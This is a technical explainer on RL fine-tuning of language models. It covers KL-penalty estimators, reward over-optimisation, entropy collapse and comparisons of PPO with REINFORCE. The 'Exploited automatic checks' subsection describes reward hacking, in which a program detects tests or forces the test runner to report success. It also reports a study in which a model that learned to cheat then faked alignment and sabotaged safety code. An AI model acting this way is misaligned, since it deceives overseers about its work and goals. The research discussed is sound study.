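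### Where training with k3 ends up

In the three-response example, these are the average gradients with respect to the logits of A, B and C. Training multiplies them by β and subtracts the result from the reward's gradient.

| Policy | k1 in the loss | k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.121, +0.041, +0.079) | (−0.125, +0.049, +0.076) |
| At π* with β = 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.242, −0.102, +0.344) | (−0.321, −0.008, +0.329) |

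When the policy is close to the reference model, k2 and k3 multiply the gradient by nearly the same factor, because 1 − e^(−u) is approximately u when u is small. The factors differ more as the policy moves away. For a response that the policy has made 100 times more likely, k2 multiplies the gradient by 4.6 and k3 by only 0.99. For one that it has made 100 times less likely, the factors are −4.6 and −99. Liu and colleagues expect k3 to restrain the policy too weakly late in training, and to cause extremely large updates when the policy happens to sample a response that it has made much less likely.

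At π*, the reward's gradient exactly balances the gradient of k2, so training stops there. With k3 a push of (+0.079, −0.094, +0.015) remains, and the policy moves on. It settles at the optimum for the swapped divergence, which Tang and Munos give as

π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x,y))

Here λ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. (It has nothing to do with the λ in the previous formula, and the program never computes it, just as it never computes Z(x).)

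| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| π*, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| k3 in the loss, β = 1 | 0.212 | 0.222 | 0.566 |
| π*, β = 0.1 | 0.000000005 | 0.00007 | 0.99993 |
| k3 in the loss, β = 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.946 |

π* contains the exponential of the reward, while the other solution contains only a reciprocal. At β = 0.1 the policy trained with k3 still gives the worst response once in 40 tries, and π* would give it about five times in a billion. A run with k3 in its loss is therefore not aiming at π*, and theorems about π* don't describe its result.

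### Charging a token for what follows it

The last two subsections treated each response as a single action. Real programs compute an estimate for each token and add them up, which loses part of the gradient when the penalty is in the loss. Applying k2 to the whole response squares the sum of the per-token log-ratios u_t, so the gradient multiplies every token's gradient by that sum. If each u_t is squared before adding, each token's gradient is multiplied only by its own u_t.

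Suppose that both models are equally likely to begin an answer with "Imagine", but the policy then always continues with something the reference model would never produce. A penalty inside the reward makes "Imagine" less likely, because it leads to text that is heavily penalized. A token-by-token loss doesn't penalize "Imagine", because both models give it the same probability. Tang and Munos call the resulting gradient partial at best. k3 has a further mismatch, because its tokens follow beginnings sampled from the policy, whereas the swapped divergence for whole responses would use beginnings sampled from the reference model. The table above is exact for single-token responses and only a guide for longer ones.

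Reusing a batch for several steps introduces another error, because the samples come from an older version of the model. PPO's importance ratio corrects for this when the penalty is inside the reward, but a penalty in a separate loss term needs its own weights, which Liu and colleagues say implementations commonly omit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine which weight each variant requires on reused samples in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) builds on the squared estimate to give one loss for both fresh and old data.

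### How much the choice matters in practice

Tang and Munos first tested a problem with 100 possible outcomes, where they could compute π*. With the correct gradient, the policy moved towards π* and got closer when they used more samples per update. With k1 or k3 in the loss, the policy got no closer to π* than the reference model was.

The difference was much smaller on a real task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, and the correct gradient and k3 in the loss reached about the same reward for a given divergence. They attribute this to the policy staying near the reference model, where the two divergences nearly coincide. To test the opposite case, they dropped the reward and trained the 8-billion-parameter model only to reduce its divergence from a 70-billion-parameter one. k3 in the loss reduced the divergence only a little, the correct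 token-by-token gradient reduced it more, and the gradient for whole responses reduced it most.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics using RLOO with five responses per prompt and values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimate and placement | Outcome |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable, best scores |
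| k1 in the loss | Unstable in many runs |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Stable, lower scores |

The collapse with k3 in the reward plausibly occurs because the penalty's gradient has two opposing parts. Weighting ∇log π_θ by k3 gives the gradient of KL(π_θ‖π_ref) minus the token-by-token gradient of KL(π_ref‖π_θ). Subtracting the second gradient pushes the policy away from text that the reference model writes. In the three-response example after one step, the two parts nearly cancel, shrinking the penalty's gradient from (−0.121, +0.041, +0.079) to (+0.004, −0.008, +0.004). Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to high bias and variance.

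With the Qwen model at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by an average of 6% (in relative terms) on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. With Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (16%) than on the sciences (4%), so the result doesn't show that a correct penalty mainly helps with unfamiliar subjects. The comparison also changes two things at once, the direction of the divergence and whether a token is penalized for divergence in the tokens after it. The same β also restrains the two methods by different amounts, which matters because lower β gave higher scores with both. Even so, k1 in the reward has the right gradient and takes no extra work to implement, so it is the sensible default for fresh samples.

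### When the reward rises and quality falls

A correctly implemented penalty still pulls only towards the reference model. It contains no information about where the reward is wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgement is too expensive to collect at every step, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for it. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning fitted

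gold score = d (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a poorer proxy, with a lower ratio of a to b, reaches its peak sooner. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score there. In their setting the penalty acted much like stopping early, though they cautioned that the result might be sensitive to other settings.

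Newer experiments also found a drawback to strengthening the penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varies β for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarises Reddit posts. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference model but limited what it could discover. The paper's own method suppresses updates where the reward model looks unreliable, and it reached a higher peak gold reward at a moderate divergence. It also won 60% of comparisons, against 6% for a method that uses three reward models together. This gap is large and comes from the paper that proposed the winning method, so it may reflect how well the rival suited this task as much as the merit of the idea.

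Another approach moves the reference model. If training converges to π*, and the developer then makes that policy the new reference and trains again with the same β, the new target is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) × exp(r(x,y)/β) = π_ref(y|x) exp(2r(x,y)/β)

After i rounds of resetting the reference, the target is the one that β/i would have given with the original reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the two methods. Lowering β to β/i in round i while keeping the original reference beat a fixed β, but resetting the reference did better still. The proposed reason is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved accurate, while a weaker penalty lets it move elsewhere. So when the reward model is reliable only in some regions, the result depends on how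 the policy approaches the target as well as on the target itself. Training longer between resets also helped.

The harm that the penalty can fail to prevent depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Suppose that a response's reward is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with variance one under the reference model. Then π* raises average quality and average error by 1/β each. Half of the gain in reward comes from error, but weakening the penalty never lowers average quality.

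*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors behave differently, because their enormous values, though rare, are common enough for a policy to exploit despite the divergence penalty. If the probability of an error above t is 1/t², the reference model writes a response overrated by more than a million once in 10^12 tries. A policy that writes one every thousand tries, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 1,000 points of average reward with almost no change in true quality. Its divergence from the reference model is only about 0.001 × log(10^9), or 0.02, so even with β = 10 the penalty is only 0.2 points. Such errors also make the sum Z(x) infinite, which can easily be prevented by capping the reward, as Dymetman's upper limit does. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also measured existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, so heavy tails are more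 a concern for future reward sources than for current ones.

### Exploited automatic checks

Replacing the reward model with an automatic check removes the model's errors of judgement, but the check can still have gaps. A coding task that rewards passing tests also rewards a program that detects the tests, or one that makes the test runner exit early and report success. Researchers call exploiting such gaps reward hacking. These responses can be short and fluent, so the KL penalty on them may be small.

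In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used in production and knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the coding tasks, for instance by pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code meant for safety research. Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts then restored good behaviour in conversation, but the model still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

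Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the third measure, the model still cheated but showed much less of the other misbehaviour, apparently because it no longer learned to associate cheating with being a harmful system. The researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and picked vulnerable environments, so the study shows that ordinary training can produce this generalisation, but not how often it does. Someone who discovers an exploit in a training run therefore has reason to be concerned about its wider effects on the model, as well as the wasted run.

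### Loss of variety

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are:

H = −Σ_v π_θ(v|…) log π_θ(v|…)

The entropy of the model's next-token distribution is a sum over the vocabulary, and programs average it over the tokens of sampled responses. If only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If one of the two has a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.06 nats. Entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning, sometimes close to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse.

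*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a feedback loop in which training makes successful tokens likelier, so the policy explores less, finds fewer new successes and reinforces a narrower set. Entropy falls when the rewarded tokens are already likely, as they mostly are with a capable pretrained model. But in the three-response example, the first gradient step raises entropy from 1.03 to 1.09 because the best response was the rarest, so the collection's claim that making successful tokens likelier lowers entropy by definition is not quite right.

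Training can also reduce variety when correct answers earn equal rewards. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, and the policy gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another 20% and wrong answers 40%. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. But the exact gradient on a response's logit is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.16 for the first and 0.08 for the second. Each step therefore widens the first answer's lead, though both are equally good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward itself. On this account, a KL penalty only counteracts the collapse, and balancing the two takes careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, so that outcomes no longer benefit from already being common.

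The penalised target can be narrow too. The odds between two responses under π* are their odds under the reference model multiplied by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.01, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If the rewards are equal, the odds don't change, so a correct solution that the reference model writes a hundred times less often than another stays a hundred times rarer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that weak penalties and equal verifiable rewards commonly produce concentrated targets in either direction of the KL divergence, in which case even perfect optimisation would reduce variety.

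Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured how entropy relates to performance while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They computed rank correlations over the course of training, where +1 means that entropy and the score always rise and fall together:

| Benchmark | Average accuracy over 64 attempts | At least one success in 64 |
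|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | +0.09 | +0.46 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | −0.13 | +0.59 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | −0.15 | +0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (instructions) | +0.63 | −0.32 |

On mathematics, higher entropy went with a better chance of solving a problem at least once, but its correlation with average accuracy was weak, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. On coding, average accuracy improved as entropy fell. Entropy is therefore a poor measure of quality. These are also correlations within training runs, where many things change at once.

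Experiments that change entropy directly give firmer evidence. Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting value with a bonus that switches on only when entropy drops below a threshold and grows for as long as entropy stays there. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the ordinary run, in which entropy collapsed and accuracy levelled off early. So a policy can become more accurate without losing variety. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.005 prevented collapse more effectively than one of 0.001 and gave better test results. A fixed coefficient is hard to set, though, because too large a value makes entropy rise sharply.

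Low entropy also made the Qwen model's probabilities less informative. Before training, the model gave correct responses clearly higher probabilities than wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them, most of all in runs where entropy fell furthest.

Several ordinary training settings affect entropy. Raising PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, as DAPO does, stopped the collapse in Jin's experiments and increased entropy. Reducing the lower limit made the collapse worse. Taking two or four gradient steps per batch instead of one accelerated any existing rise or fall in entropy. The extra steps raised the training reward but improved average accuracy on the mathematics tests by less than one point and reduced the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. Less varied training problems also lowered entropy. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions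 in RLVR* (2025), sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, only postpones the collapse.

### What to log

No single curve shows all of these failures, so it is useful to track the training reward, the divergence from the reference model, entropy, response length, the reward on held-out prompts, and an evaluation that training does not optimise. That evaluation can come from people, a separately trained reward model, or stricter tests kept out of training. Scoring responses to held-out prompts with the same reward model will reveal memorised answers, but not the reward model's mistakes.

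| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and KL rise, independent judgement falls | Over-optimisation of the reward | Return to the checkpoint where judgement peaked; strengthen the penalty or collect new comparisons |
| Reward jumps within a few steps | The policy has found an exploit | Read the highest-scoring responses before continuing |
| KL rises, reward stays flat | Noise, or a penalty that does nothing | Lower the learning rate; check for k1 in the loss and for mismatched software |
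| KL and reward both stay near their starting values | Too much restraint, or no usable signal | Lower β; check how many groups have equal rewards |
| Entropy falls, single-attempt accuracy rises, success over many attempts falls | Loss of variety | Raise the upper clipping limit, add an entropy bonus or vary the prompts |
| Length keeps growing after the reward levels off | Division by length, or padding that the reward model likes | Check the loss formula and compare responses of equal length |

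KL logs need a note of their units, since some programs report the divergence per token and others per response. For right-or-wrong rewards there is also a yardstick. Raising the success rate on a prompt from p to q requires a divergence per response of at least

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which for a rise from 20% to 80% is only 0.83. If the log shows 30, most of the drift has nothing to do with getting answers right. It may be a harmless change of style, but this is where lost skills and odd habits would also appear. k1 is the safer estimate to log, with a large sample to reduce its noise. A gap between the averages of k1 and k3 hints that the policy has abandoned part of what the reference model writes.

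### How developers choose β

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, and multiplying both by ten leaves π* unchanged. When two responses differ in reward by Δr, π* raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one by a factor of e^(Δr/β). If rewards have a standard deviation of one, this factor for two responses one standard deviation apart is 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1.

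Most developers try a few values of β and compare the resulting models at equal divergence, using independent judgements. In a typical result, from *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the middle of three values, 0.03, did best by the third round of training. The larger value restricted the policy too much, and the smaller one gave less stable gains. The experiment changed the strength of an exploration bonus along with β, so the best value is specific to that method.

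The alternative is to choose a target KL divergence and adjust β to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues compared the measured KL with the target after each batch, then raised β if the KL was too high or lowered it if the KL was too low, by at most 2% per update. This makes runs with different reward scales easier to compare, but it requires choosing a target instead of β. The objective also changes during training as β changes, so the run as a whole has no single optimal policy π*.

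### Why many runs set β to zero

When a reliable automatic check supplies the reward, a correct answer remains correct however far the policy has moved, and the policy may need to depart from the reference model's usual patterns to produce long chains of reasoning. Dymetman notes that advocates of dropping the penalty consider it needlessly conservative for such training. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would take.

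Removing the penalty produced only small measured gains. *AGPO* (2026) compares three values of the penalty's weight, β, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On AIME 2024, accuracy on a single attempt was 30.1% at β = 0, 29.2% at 0.0005 and 28.5% at 0.001, and the other four benchmarks showed the same order. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts barely changed. But performance at β = 0 fell noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps. According to the paper, the method depends less on the penalty than GRPO or PPO does because it learns mainly from wrong answers.

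The penalty is returning in long training runs. Liu and colleagues cite ProRL, a project that kept the penalty (using k2 in the loss) and periodically reset the reference model. This avoided the loss of performance that had led DAPO's developers to drop the penalty. The penalty can also help when training uses stale samples. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles with responses from policies up to 20 versions old. Some runs were unstable without a penalty, and β = 0.005 was enough to stabilize them, with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

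A developer also cannot get the penalty's benefits at β = 0 by choosing a better target. The obvious target is the reference model restricted to correct answers, which π* approaches as β shrinks. Dymetman shows that a policy cannot minimise its divergence from that model, because a softmax always gives wrong answers some probability, which makes the divergence infinite. A small positive β keeps the problem well defined.

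For a learned reward, the evidence favours keeping the KL penalty, with the k1 estimate included in the reward, and using an independent evaluation to decide when to stop. For a short run with a reliable automatic check and fresh samples, it is reasonable to start without the penalty (β = 0), as long as the developer still measures the divergence occasionally on a few hundred prompts. This measurement needs the reference model only briefly and gives some warning before a long run starts to decline.

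## Choosing between PPO and REINFORCE

PPO and REINFORCE estimate the same gradient and neither needs Z(x), so a developer chooses between them based on the computing resources they need, the noise in their gradient estimates, and their reliability. A developer can remove PPO's critic or its clipping without removing the other, so a poor result for PPO in an experiment may have little to do with the critic.

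### Memory

With the usual optimiser, a trained parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a 32-bit copy of the weight and two running averages. A frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes for its weight. A network of 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 GB if it is trained and 14 GB if it is frozen.

| | PPO | REINFORCE | Weighted likelihood |
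|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 112 GB | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| Critic (trained) | 112 GB | – | – |
| Reference model (frozen) | 14 GB | 14 GB | – |
| Reward model (frozen) | 14 GB | 14 GB | – |
| Total | 252 GB | 140 GB | 112 GB |

The last column applies when someone has already generated and scored the responses, so some of the computation happens earlier. All three totals exclude the memory needed to generate text and to store activations, the intermediate results used to compute gradients. PPO's networks need at least four processors with 80 GB of memory each, and REINFORCE's need at least two.

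The critic accounts for 44% of PPO's total memory. A run with an automatic check and no drift penalty doesn't need the two frozen models, so the critic's share rises to half, 112 GB out of 224. *What Broke & Why* also puts the saving from dropping the critic at close to half of the run's memory. The saving is much smaller with low-rank adapters, which freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones. If the adapters have 10% as many parameters as the model, each trained network takes 14 GB for the frozen weights and 11 GB for training the adapters, so dropping the critic saves 25 GB instead of 112.

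### Computing time and generation

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) counts the operations in a PPO step. Running T tokens through a network of P parameters takes about 2PT operations, and training on them takes about 6PT. After generation, PPO runs the tokens once through the policy and once through the critic, then trains both, which takes 16PT in total. Without the critic, the total is 8PT. A reference model and a reward model of the same size would each add 2PT to both totals. In a run on eight processors, freezing the critic instead of training it cut the median step time by 28%, from 582 to 421 seconds, and saved 9.4 GB of memory per processor.

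Generating outputs also takes GPU time, so the critic accounts for a smaller share of the total. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) estimate that generation took about 80% of the GPU-hours when they used GRPO, which has no critic, to train terminal agents (models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer). If training the policy takes the other 20%, a critic of the same size would add roughly the same amount again, and dropping it would save about a sixth of PPO's total GPU-hours.

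Generating fewer responses would save more. On the same figures, PPO with half as many responses would use 60 units of compute, against 100 for GRPO with all of them. Each response from an agent also uses resources outside the GPU, such as test environments and paid tools. So the critic can make up for the compute it uses if it lets the policy learn from noticeably fewer responses.

### The study that reopened the question

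In 2024, when PPO was the standard algorithm for RLHF, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that it solves a problem pretrained models mostly don't have, which is noise in the gradient. They expected little noise because these models concentrate their probability on a few tokens. They measured a Llama model after supervised training and found that, after the first token of a response, it put about 60% of its probability on the single most likely token and more than 90% on the top 16.

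They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They also trained Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on HH, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with a helpful and harmless assistant. GPT-4 then compared each model's outputs on 1,000 test prompts with the reference summaries for TL;DR and with the responses labellers had preferred for HH. The first three columns give the percentage of comparisons each method won.

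| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Tokens per response (HH, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 52.8 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
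| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

REINFORCE here uses a moving average as its baseline. The vanilla policy gradient keeps PPO's critic as a baseline but sets λ to 1 and removes clipping and the importance ratio. RAFT samples k responses, picks the one with the highest reward and trains on it as a supervised example. DPO trains directly on the labelled pairs, without a reward model or any sampling.

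REINFORCE beat PPO in all three settings, by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points. The vanilla policy gradient, which also has a critic, beat PPO by 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Replacing its critic with a moving average added only the remaining 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, so most of PPO's deficit comes from something other than having a critic.

Clipping is an unlikely cause. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO clipped less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning clipping off made no meaningful difference to the reward. But the reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, which made PPO rely more on the critic's predictions and less on the actual outcome.

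RLOO's lead over PPO is larger, up to 32 points, but partly reflects more sampling. In these experiments, a larger k meant more responses for the same number of training steps, so RLOO with k = 4 learned from more text than PPO. Comparing RLOO with RAFT is fairer because both used the same k. Averaged over the three settings, RLOO's win rate was 61.3% with k = 2 and 61.9% with k = 4, while RAFT's was 56.1% and 59.5%.

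RAFT keeps only the best response, so a mistake in picking it does more harm. Adding random noise to the rewards hurt RAFT much more than RLOO at the two larger noise levels. A stronger drift penalty also affected RAFT more. At β = 0.25 and above, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and still drifted further from the reference model.

DPO is in the category that needs the fewest resources, yet it beat single-sample REINFORCE on both HH settings. It lost to single-sample REINFORCE on TL;DR, and its responses were by far the longest.

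### Whether PPO had a fair chance

PPO's responses on HH with Llama averaged 16.5 tokens, or about a dozen words. GPT-4 was instructed to pick the more helpful response, and a response that short will often lose. In the table, the win rate rises with response length at every step from PPO to RLOO with k = 4, which averaged 60.6 tokens. Length might therefore explain much of this ranking.

The judge's taste doesn't fully explain PPO's worse results, because the reward model that PPO was optimising also scored its responses below those of REINFORCE and RLOO. The cause could be the algorithm or the way the researchers set it up. They tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, but settled on the same one for every method, so the extra option gave RLOO no advantage. They don't describe tuning the critic's learning rate separately or training the critic before the policy, a step that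 later work found essential for long responses.

On TL;DR, where the outputs are summaries and short answers are less of a disadvantage, PPO's win rate was only 3.1 points below REINFORCE's. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two win rates is about 2 points, so this gap could be due to chance. The experiments give good reason to doubt that PPO is worth the extra resources it needs in RLHF with short responses, but they are much weaker evidence that PPO is inherently worse.

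Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, addressed the tuning problem by giving each algorithm the same budget. They compared seventeen algorithms (by their own count) on TL;DR and HH, starting from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. For each algorithm they tried three values of each of three settings. The whole comparison took more than 3,500 runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU processors. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model judged the results against the starting model's responses on 200 prompts. These are the percentages won by the methods most relevant here:

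| Method | TL;DR, 2B reward model | HH, 2B reward model | TL;DR, 7B reward model | HH, 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54 | 57 | 58 | 59 |
| REINFORCE | 60 | 62 | 64 | 67 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66 | 64 | 69 | 69 |
| GRPO | 65 | 63 | 75 | 68 |
| DPO, with fresh responses | 62 | 67 | 69 | 69 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 64 | 52 | 68 | 58 |

Best-of-N cloning imitates the best of several samples, much like RAFT. This version of DPO collects new preferences during training, so it differs from the version Ahmadian and colleagues tested.

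PPO scores 7 to 12 points lower than REINFORCE with a baseline in all four columns. With 200 prompts, the standard error of each difference is about 5 points, so the larger gaps are probably real, but the smallest might not be. The judge's verdicts matched the correct answer only about 70% of the time. Random errors would shrink true differences to 40% of their size (0.7 − 0.3), so they can't have created PPO's deficit, but a systematic preference, such as one for longer text, could have.

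The equal budget still didn't cover the settings that PPO depends on most. The sweep varied the learning rate and the strength of the drift penalty for every algorithm. For PPO, it also varied the sampling temperature (1, 1.5 and 2), but not λ, the clipping limit or the critic's learning rate. Most methods also did best at or near the lowest learning rate tried, which suggests that better values lay outside the range. The comparison is useful evidence in favour of REINFORCE for someone who wants good results without knowing PPO well, but weaker evidence of what an experienced team could get from PPO.

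### Removing clipping alone

Carrino and colleagues tested clipping separately from the critic. Their REINFORCE runs with relative rewards, described earlier, used a method they call RGRA, which is GRPO without the importance ratio or clipping. They compared RGRA with GRPO on nine benchmarks, using the same three small models, trained with low-rank adapters on 1,800 school mathematics problems.

RGRA won 17 of the 27 comparisons, lost nine and tied one. Coin flips would produce at least 17 wins in 26 about 8% of the time, and the benchmarks are not independent. The result is therefore not convincing evidence that clipping does harm. Average scores on the five English mathematics benchmarks were 26.5 against 25.6 for the smallest model, 38.3 against 37.3 for the largest, and nearly equal for the third model. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that small models learned just as well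 without clipping.

Two other simplifications failed. Training only on responses with above-average rewards made the 0.5-billion-parameter model collapse within 20 steps, and its average score on English mathematics fell to 17.0, below the 19.8 it had before training. RAFT, which also learns only from good responses, lowered that average to 8.7. The larger models didn't collapse with either method but still did worse than with GRPO. Removing PPO's clipping is therefore safer than removing negative advantages, at least in models this small.

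### The case for a critic

The summaries and chat responses above were mostly under 100 tokens long. Learning with REINFORCE is harder when a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning or spends an hour operating a computer, because one final reward is the only signal for every step.

Wei and colleagues show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of the plain REINFORCE estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. A critic can reduce this variance by giving each token its own advantage.

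Critics need more careful training than they received in early PPO runs. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* proposes VC-PPO, which pretrains the critic to match the starting policy and uses different values of λ for the critic and the policy. A common choice is λ = 1 for the critic and a lower value for the policy. VC-PPO significantly outperformed ordinary PPO on tests of mathematics, programming and science. This comparison shows that bad critics had limited PPO's performance, but it did not include REINFORCE, so it doesn't show that a good critic is better than none.

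VAPO, another method from 2025, adjusts the policy's λ to the length H of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

The constant α controls how much the policy's updates depend on the actual outcome. At the first token of a long response, the full outcome has a weight of about e^(−1/α), which is 14% at α = 0.5 and 51% at α = 1.5. This weight stays about the same as responses get longer, whereas with a fixed λ below 1 it shrinks towards zero. Wei and colleagues note that VAPO and similar methods reported strong results against GRPO, but typically at a single batch size and on a narrow range of tasks.

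A critic can also take inputs that must be withheld from the policy, such as a problem's reference solution or a program's hidden tests. This doesn't bias the gradient as long as the critic is used as a baseline and the extra information doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to choose. A group mean can't use a reference solution in this way.

Noisy rewards are another reason to use a critic. If a grader sometimes marks a correct answer as wrong, REINFORCE applies the whole error to every token. PPO with a lower λ relies more on the critic's predictions, which average over many past grades. Ahmadian and colleagues accept that some bias is worth trading for less noise when the environment is highly random. However, they added noise to the rewards only for RLOO and RAFT, so their experiments don't show whether it would have affected PPO less.

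### Measuring whether the critic helps

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, derive a test from explained variance, the measure of critic quality introduced with PPO. Let S be the variance of the true expected reward across points in the responses, N the variance of the critic's errors, and R the randomness that remains in the final reward. Then

explained variance = (S − N)/(S + R)

The result is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than the quantity it is trained to predict. Suppose half of the responses are correct, so the total variance is 0.25, with S = 0.05 and R = 0.20. A critic with N = 0.02 explains only 12% of the variance but still does better than a constant. With N = 0.08, the result is −12%, and the run would do better without the critic.

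The formula describes advantages at λ = 1, and the constant must suit the comparison. If two prompts have success rates of 90% and 10%, a critic that predicts 0.9 for every token on the first and 0.1 for every token on the second explains 64% of the variance across the batch. But it explains none of the variance within either prompt, and a group mean would provide the same information. A comparison with GRPO should therefore use explained variance calculated separately for each prompt, as Pan and colleagues do.

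In a PPO run on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the critic's explained variance stayed low for roughly the first 150 steps, while the gradients were large and the success rate was unstable. Training the critic alone for 200 steps first, or using the mean reward in place of the critic early on, made learning faster and steadier. In a test on FrozenLake, a grid game with random slips, adding noise to a well-trained critic made the policy progressively worse.

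Their own method, EVPO, computes explained variance at each step and uses the critic only when it is positive. These are the best success rates on validation tasks, in percent:

| Task | Before training | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 13.9 | 31.4 | 15.6 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake | 13.3 | 61.1 | 23.4 | 68.4 |
| WebShop (shopping on a simulated site) | 2.5 | 25.2 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
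| Competition mathematics | 33.2 | 37.3 | 37.9 | 41.6 |

PPO did far better than GRPO on the three tasks with many turns, and about equally well on mathematics. Each figure comes from only 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, so the 0.6-point difference on mathematics is too small to be meaningful. EVPO's lead needs independent confirmation. EVPO also doesn't save the memory the critic takes up, since it keeps training the critic even when not using it.

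### How batch size changes the answer

The most systematic comparison so far suggests that PPO and GRPO each perform better under different conditions. Wei and colleagues did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the number of responses per update. Both methods used the same policy loss, so they differed mainly in how they calculated advantages.

Averaging over more responses removes noise but leaves bias unchanged. To express this, the researchers measure how closely an estimated gradient points in the direction of the true one, where 1 means exactly the right direction. For a batch of B responses the expected value is approximately

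c/√(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the value that an unlimited batch would reach, and ν measures the noise. A critic typically lowers ν, but its errors also lower c. The figures below are invented to show the effect, with c = 0.8 and ν = 500 for the method with a critic, and c = 1 and ν = 2,000 for the one without:

| Responses per update | With critic | Without critic |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 512 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
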